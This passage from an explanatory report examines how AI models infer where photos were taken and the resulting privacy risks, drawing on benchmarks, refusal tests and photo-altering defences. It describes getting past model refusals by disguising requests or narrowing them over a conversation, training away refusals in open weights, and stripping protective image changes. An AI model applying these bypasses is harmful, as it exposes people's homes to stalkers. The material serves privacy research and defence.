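Reports also come after the harm has started. At the CCDH's estimated rate, each day of delay in the Grok case meant about 270,000 more sexualised images. Companies do seem to learn from such cases. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most large platforms treated AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 reports to the EU, but considered generative AI across all kinds of harm in 2026. These risk reports don't establish whether users are safer.

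### Models that developers cannot monitor

Most of these methods require the developer to run the model on its own computers. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can run the model privately and train away its refusals, and the developer can't see or group requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. To link accounts, for example, someone could do the summarising and ranking on a private machine and send only ordinary queries to a search engine.

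Tests before release therefore matter more for these models, and some of their developers have no past conversations of their own to replay. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute, a public collection of conversations that people had agreed to share. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to be useful for ordinary chat, but the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and provide little evidence about models that browse or use other tools.

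A developer can also offer the model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights, since it can't take them back afterward. During that time it can watch for unexpected uses and still decide not to publish. It would learn less about what people will do once they can modify the model and attach their own tools.

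## When a capability has good and bad uses, should the model refuse, and how is that tested?

A developer that knows its model can locate photographs still has to decide when it should. Journalists have to confirm where a video was filmed before publishing it, for example when it is said to show an attack on a particular town. A model can suggest where to look, and the journalist can check the suggestion against satellite images, so even an uncertain guess saves time. In Bellingcat's 2025 test, several of OpenAI's models were better than Google Lens at locating photographs. Blind people also ask models to describe their surroundings, and travellers want to find the beach in a friend's picture.

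A stalker can check guesses too. Newspapers reported in 2019 that a man had worked out where the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka lived from the reflections in her eyes in selfies she had posted, and had assaulted her. Refusals could still help, because few people have the patience to do this without a language model, as he did, and using one takes almost none. DoxBench has 46 photos that show the surroundings mainly as reflections. Luo and colleagues found that o3 placed six of them in the right neighbourhood and two on the right block.

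The UK AI Security Institute funded the research project behind *Nowhere to Hide?*, a 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International. The group accepts that geolocation may help investigative journalism and robotics, but focuses on the risks, including covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details online). It also warns that people may speak or protest less freely if anyone can locate their photos, and that social media companies could make money from the locations they infer. A chatbot that refuses would do little to stop police forces or social media companies, which can run their own models, but it could do more to stop an ordinary person with a grudge.

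In April 2025, OpenAI allowed its models to work out where photos were taken, citing accessibility, research and emergency response, but trained them to refuse requests for private information. A user may type "Where is this?" about a photo of a café or a photo of a woman at her home, so the model has to judge from the picture whether the address is private. A test that only counts refusals can't measure that judgement, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

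### Scoring how precise an answer should be

In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built VLM-GeoPrivacy, a test that penalises vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, for saying too much or too little about where a picture was taken. It draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Someone who poses in front of a famous landmark probably doesn't mind people knowing where it is, but someone who posts a picture of a political protest may not realise that a model can locate it, and the answer could expose everyone in the crowd.

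The researchers started with more than 100,000 photos from public datasets and selected 1,200 with sensitive content, such as bystanders, children or a protest. For each photo, annotators answered six questions about the context, including whether the photographer meant to show the place, whether a face was visible, and whether the photographer had probably overlooked a clue. They then chose how much a model should reveal about the location: nothing useful, the country or city, or the exact place. Their guidelines made the most cautious option the default for children, unlawful acts and politically sensitive events.

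To check consistency, the researchers had two annotators label the same 200 photos. Their agreement on the right level was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good score and shows that people can apply the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't establish that the people in the photos would agree with the guidelines.

The researchers showed the photos to 14 models. They asked directly for the location, then tried narrowing it down over a conversation, from country to city and then more precisely, as a curious user might. They also tried a known trick for getting around refusals. Another model classified how precise each answer was, and its classifications matched human judgement for about 96% of the 640 answers the researchers checked.

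| Model | Right level, plain question | Too precise, plain question | Too vague, plain question | Too precise, step-by-step conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 44.2% | 8.3% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 57.5% |

o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equally accurate, but they made opposite mistakes. o3 usually erred by revealing too much, and Claude by revealing too little. A developer that published only the accuracy would hide the difference that matters most to a stalker's victim, or to a journalist.

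About 50% is also a weak result. In the test with the trick, GPT-5 was never too vague and was too precise for 61.1% of photos, so the annotators wanted an exact location for at most about 39%. A model that always gave an exact location, without judging whether it should, would therefore be right up to 39% of the time.

On photos whose location the annotators wanted withheld, o3 disclosed too much 72% of the time after a plain question and 99% of the time in the step-by-step conversation. With the trick, however, it was too precise for only 10.6% of all photos. It seems to have detected an obvious attack and answered cautiously, but it gave nearly everything to a friendly user who asked for a little more detail each time. A test made up only of single questions and known attacks would miss this.

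The models can judge the photos somewhat better than their answers suggest. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the possible levels and a summary of the guidelines, it chose the right level for 64.7% of photos. Showing it three similar photos with the correct labels also reduced its over-precise answers by roughly a quarter or more. Most of the models were a little more cautious when a face was visible, but much less so than people were. Part of the problem seems to be that models don't apply a norm unless reminded of it, which a developer could fix more easily than a complete lack of judgement.

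Yang and colleagues measure an answer's precision separately from its correctness, so a model that confidently names the wrong street still counts as too precise. This is reasonable for privacy, because a wrong address can send a stalker to someone else's door. A deeper limitation is that the test gives each photo one right response no matter who is asking. The photo contains evidence about what the photographer wanted but almost none about the user. A journalist verifying footage of a protest needs the exact location that the guidelines tell a model to withhold.

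Asking users for their purpose would help honest ones but wouldn't stop a stalker from lying. A developer could instead make the cautious answer the default and give fuller answers to news organisations and emergency services that it has vetted. Freelancers and local investigators would probably get only the cautious answer, since they are harder to vet. It would be simpler to let an administrator limit every answer to, say, the city, as several of the same researchers proposed in an earlier paper. But that limit would block the café's address as well as the stranger's, and an investigator often needs the exact street.

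### When a missing answer is not a refusal

Models from different developers, and even from the same one, differed widely in how often they gave an address on DoxBench, but differences in policy may not be the reason. With a single guess, o3 gave a checkable address for 81% of photos, GPT-4.1 for 83%, GPT-4o for 13% and Claude Opus 4 for 24%. These figures count only answers that contained an address in the required format, so a refusal scores zero, as does admitting to not knowing or giving a helpful answer in the wrong format.

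GPT-4o's results suggest that it often gave no address because it had low confidence in the location. Nearly half of the addresses it gave were within 564 metres of the correct location, compared with 18% of o3's, so it appears to have answered mainly when the photo was easy to locate. Luo and colleagues then asked models to analyse the visual clues before answering, and GPT-4o gave an address for 74% of the photos it had previously left unanswered. Only 11.6% of those photos received an address within 564 metres of the correct location. Claude Opus 4 gave an address for 94% of the photos it had skipped, with a median error of 21 km.

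So a harmless change to the prompt removed most of the non-answers, which presumably wouldn't have happened if the model had a firm policy of refusing. But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the photos in DoxBench that are hardest to locate also tend to be the most private. Skipping difficult photos would therefore produce similar figures to skipping photos of people's homes.

GPT-4o also looks cautious in DoxBench, but in VLM-GeoPrivacy it gave too precise a location for 44% of photos. The two tests used different photos and different requests, as DoxBench asked for a full address and VLM-GeoPrivacy accepted any description of the place. Claude Sonnet 4 held back in both, which is better evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. To find out whether a model is declining to locate a photo or is unable to, a developer could give the same photos to a helpful-only version.

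### Instructions, filters and blurring

Luo and colleagues also tested five ways of protecting people. The easiest to apply was an instruction in the prompt that described three levels of privacy risk and told the model to refuse requests at any of them. The table gives the share of photos for which each model still supplied an address.

| Model | Harmless photos, before and after | Homes with nobody in view, before and after | People at a home, before and after |
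|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% → 32% | 100% → 2% | 88% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% → 82% | 68% → 4% | 70% → 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 98% | 98% → 78% | 100% → 54% |

The researchers conclude that models given such instructions refuse too many harmless requests and still answer too many risky ones. That is fair for o3 and GPT-4.1, but Gemini kept most of its usefulness and stopped answering nearly all the questions about homes. It was much worse at protecting people in public places, where it still gave an address for 62% of photos. Since one paragraph of instructions can do this much, a developer that trains a model to make the same distinction can probably do better.

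Refusals mostly stop people who don't try very hard to get around them. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) got past the refusals of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 every time in one experiment by disguising the request. They also found that over 94% of refusals to locate a photo described its clues in detail and withheld only the location. A user could enter those clues into a search engine. A better safeguard test would therefore check both whether the model refused and what information the refusal contained.

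Luo and colleagues gave the photos and the question to a separate filter, Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to flag unsafe requests. It labelled every one safe, probably because neither a photo of a house nor the question "Where is it?" looks dangerous alone.

The other three methods alter the photo itself. When the researchers blurred the most revealing clues by hand, the share of photos that o3 placed within 564 metres fell from 47% to 7%, but Gemini still placed 25% within that distance. When they added a moderate amount of random noise, o3 misread street signs for "Edgewood" and "Norwood" as "Englewood" and "Dogwood", which misled its guesses. With more noise, its guesses sometimes improved again because it stopped relying on the signs and used other clues. Distinctive landmarks remained recognisable even at the highest noise level.

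The last method was adversarial noise, a pattern calculated to mislead a model. It eliminated o3's precise hits, but the test used only five images, and o3 had been precise on just two of them. With the noise added, neither o3 nor Gemini could answer simple questions about the pictures, such as what a road sign said. The noise could therefore also stop a model from helping a blind person read a menu that a friend had photographed and posted.

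### Changing a photo before posting it

Newer methods do less damage to the picture. Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image generator that builds a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Their software rebuilds the user's photo this way, and at each step makes slight changes that push it towards a false location. Since outsiders can't inspect the inner workings of GPT-5 or Claude, the software uses an open model called GeoCLIP as a stand-in. GeoCLIP converts pictures and coordinates into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture matches the place. The software tries to minimise

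1 − similarity(picture, false location) + a × roughness + b × change in edges,

where a and b set how much the appearance of the photo matters compared with the deception. The researchers are betting that changes which fool GeoCLIP will also fool the commercial models.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, take a more direct approach and change the clues in the image. Small details such as signs usually reveal the exact street, so their system, GeoShift, looks for a distant place with similar scenery and edits a few details to match it. In one example, it made a ship in San Diego appear to be in Sydney by changing the ship's name, the wording of two signs and the flag.

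The table shows how often models identified where photos were taken, before and after each kind of protection. Wang and colleagues used DoxBench photos of people at a home, while Shi and colleagues used 525 outdoor photos without famous landmarks from around the world, so their results can't be compared directly.

| Protection and model | Within 1 km, before and after | Within 25 km, before and after |
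|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 | 19.1% → 2.3% | 59.3% → 33.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% → 2.3% | 56.8% → 35.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% → 3.0% | 61.1% → 46.4% |
| GeoShift, GPT-5-mini | 17.0% → 2.5% | 48.4% → 9.1% |
| GeoShift, Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% → 3.8% | 58.5% → 12.0% |

Both methods hide the street well, but the diffusion method often leaves the city exposed. This matters less if the stalker already knows which city the victim lives in.

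Three expert raters gave the diffusion method's photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and for similarity to the originals. But the method takes about two minutes per photo on a powerful graphics card, which is a long time for a social network that handles millions of photos. The stronger version of GeoShift takes about 36 seconds and costs about six cents per photo, but it sends the original picture to a company's servers, so the user has to trust that company with the location they want to hide.

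GeoShift's protected photos also score well on standard measures of similarity, but those measures don't capture that the photos are now false. A holidaymaker may not care if a sign in the background names the wrong town. If many people posted such pictures, however, journalists would find it harder to verify real events, and verification is one of the best reasons to allow geolocation.

Attackers can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Shi and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash make three guesses, one of them was within 1 km for 9% of the protected photos. In 65% of the cases where the protection failed, the model had detected that the clues contradicted each other and rejected the false ones. Attackers would find this easier if they had several photos of the same place and the software made each one point to a different city. They can also weaken the diffusion method's protection. On a subset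 of photos, Claude Opus 4.5 placed none within 1 km after protection, but it placed 13% within that distance after the researchers ran a standard program that removes adversarial changes.

Protection against today's models may not last. GeoShield, an earlier method that alters pixels, reduced the share of photos that Claude Opus 4.5 located to within 1 km only from 19.4% to 17.1%. Shi and colleagues expect their edits to keep working longer because the edits change the evidence itself instead of exploiting one model's quirks. That seems plausible, but a better model may be better at spotting contradictions. A photo can stay online for decades, and anyone who saves a copy can try it on every new model. None of these methods helps with photos that people have already posted.

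### How privacy law treats an inferred location

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information that relates to an identifiable person, and the definition names location data as an example. If someone can tell who is in a selfie, a location that a model infers from it probably counts as personal data. The California Consumer Privacy Act lists geolocation data and postal addresses as personal information and gives extra protection to "precise geolocation". DoxBench takes its 564-metre measure from that category.

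Luo and colleagues treat each answer within that radius as a disclosure of sensitive personal information, and say the models are accurate enough to enable violations of the Californian law. The law does not clearly go that far. As they acknowledge, its definition covers location data derived from a device, such as a phone's GPS signal, so a guess based on a fence and some hills may fall outside it, even if it is just as accurate. An inferred home address could still count as ordinary personal information.

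Both laws also apply mainly to organisations. The Californian act regulates businesses, so a private individual who asks a chatbot where an ex-partner lives doesn't break it, although stalking is a crime under other laws. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which probably covers a user who is curious about a friend's holiday photo but probably not one who publishes a stranger's address.

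The developer's duty to the person in the photo is much less clear. OpenAI runs the model on its own computers and produces the location, but only because a user uploaded the picture and asked. One could argue that the company is responsible for the inference or that it merely processes data for the user. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it never receives the photo. Privacy International identifies similar gaps in accountability and calls for a harmonised approach to assessing and reducing the risks.

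Researchers also assign the job of protecting privacy to different parties. Yang and colleagues want the model to make the judgement, which in practice leaves it to the developer. Wang and colleagues would have social networks or privacy services alter photos before publication, and Shi and colleagues designed GeoShift for the person who posts. Relying on that person gives bystanders no control, and they appear in the background of about 31% of the photos in VLM-GeoPrivacy. They didn't post the picture and may not know it exists, so only the photographer, the social network or the developer can protect them.
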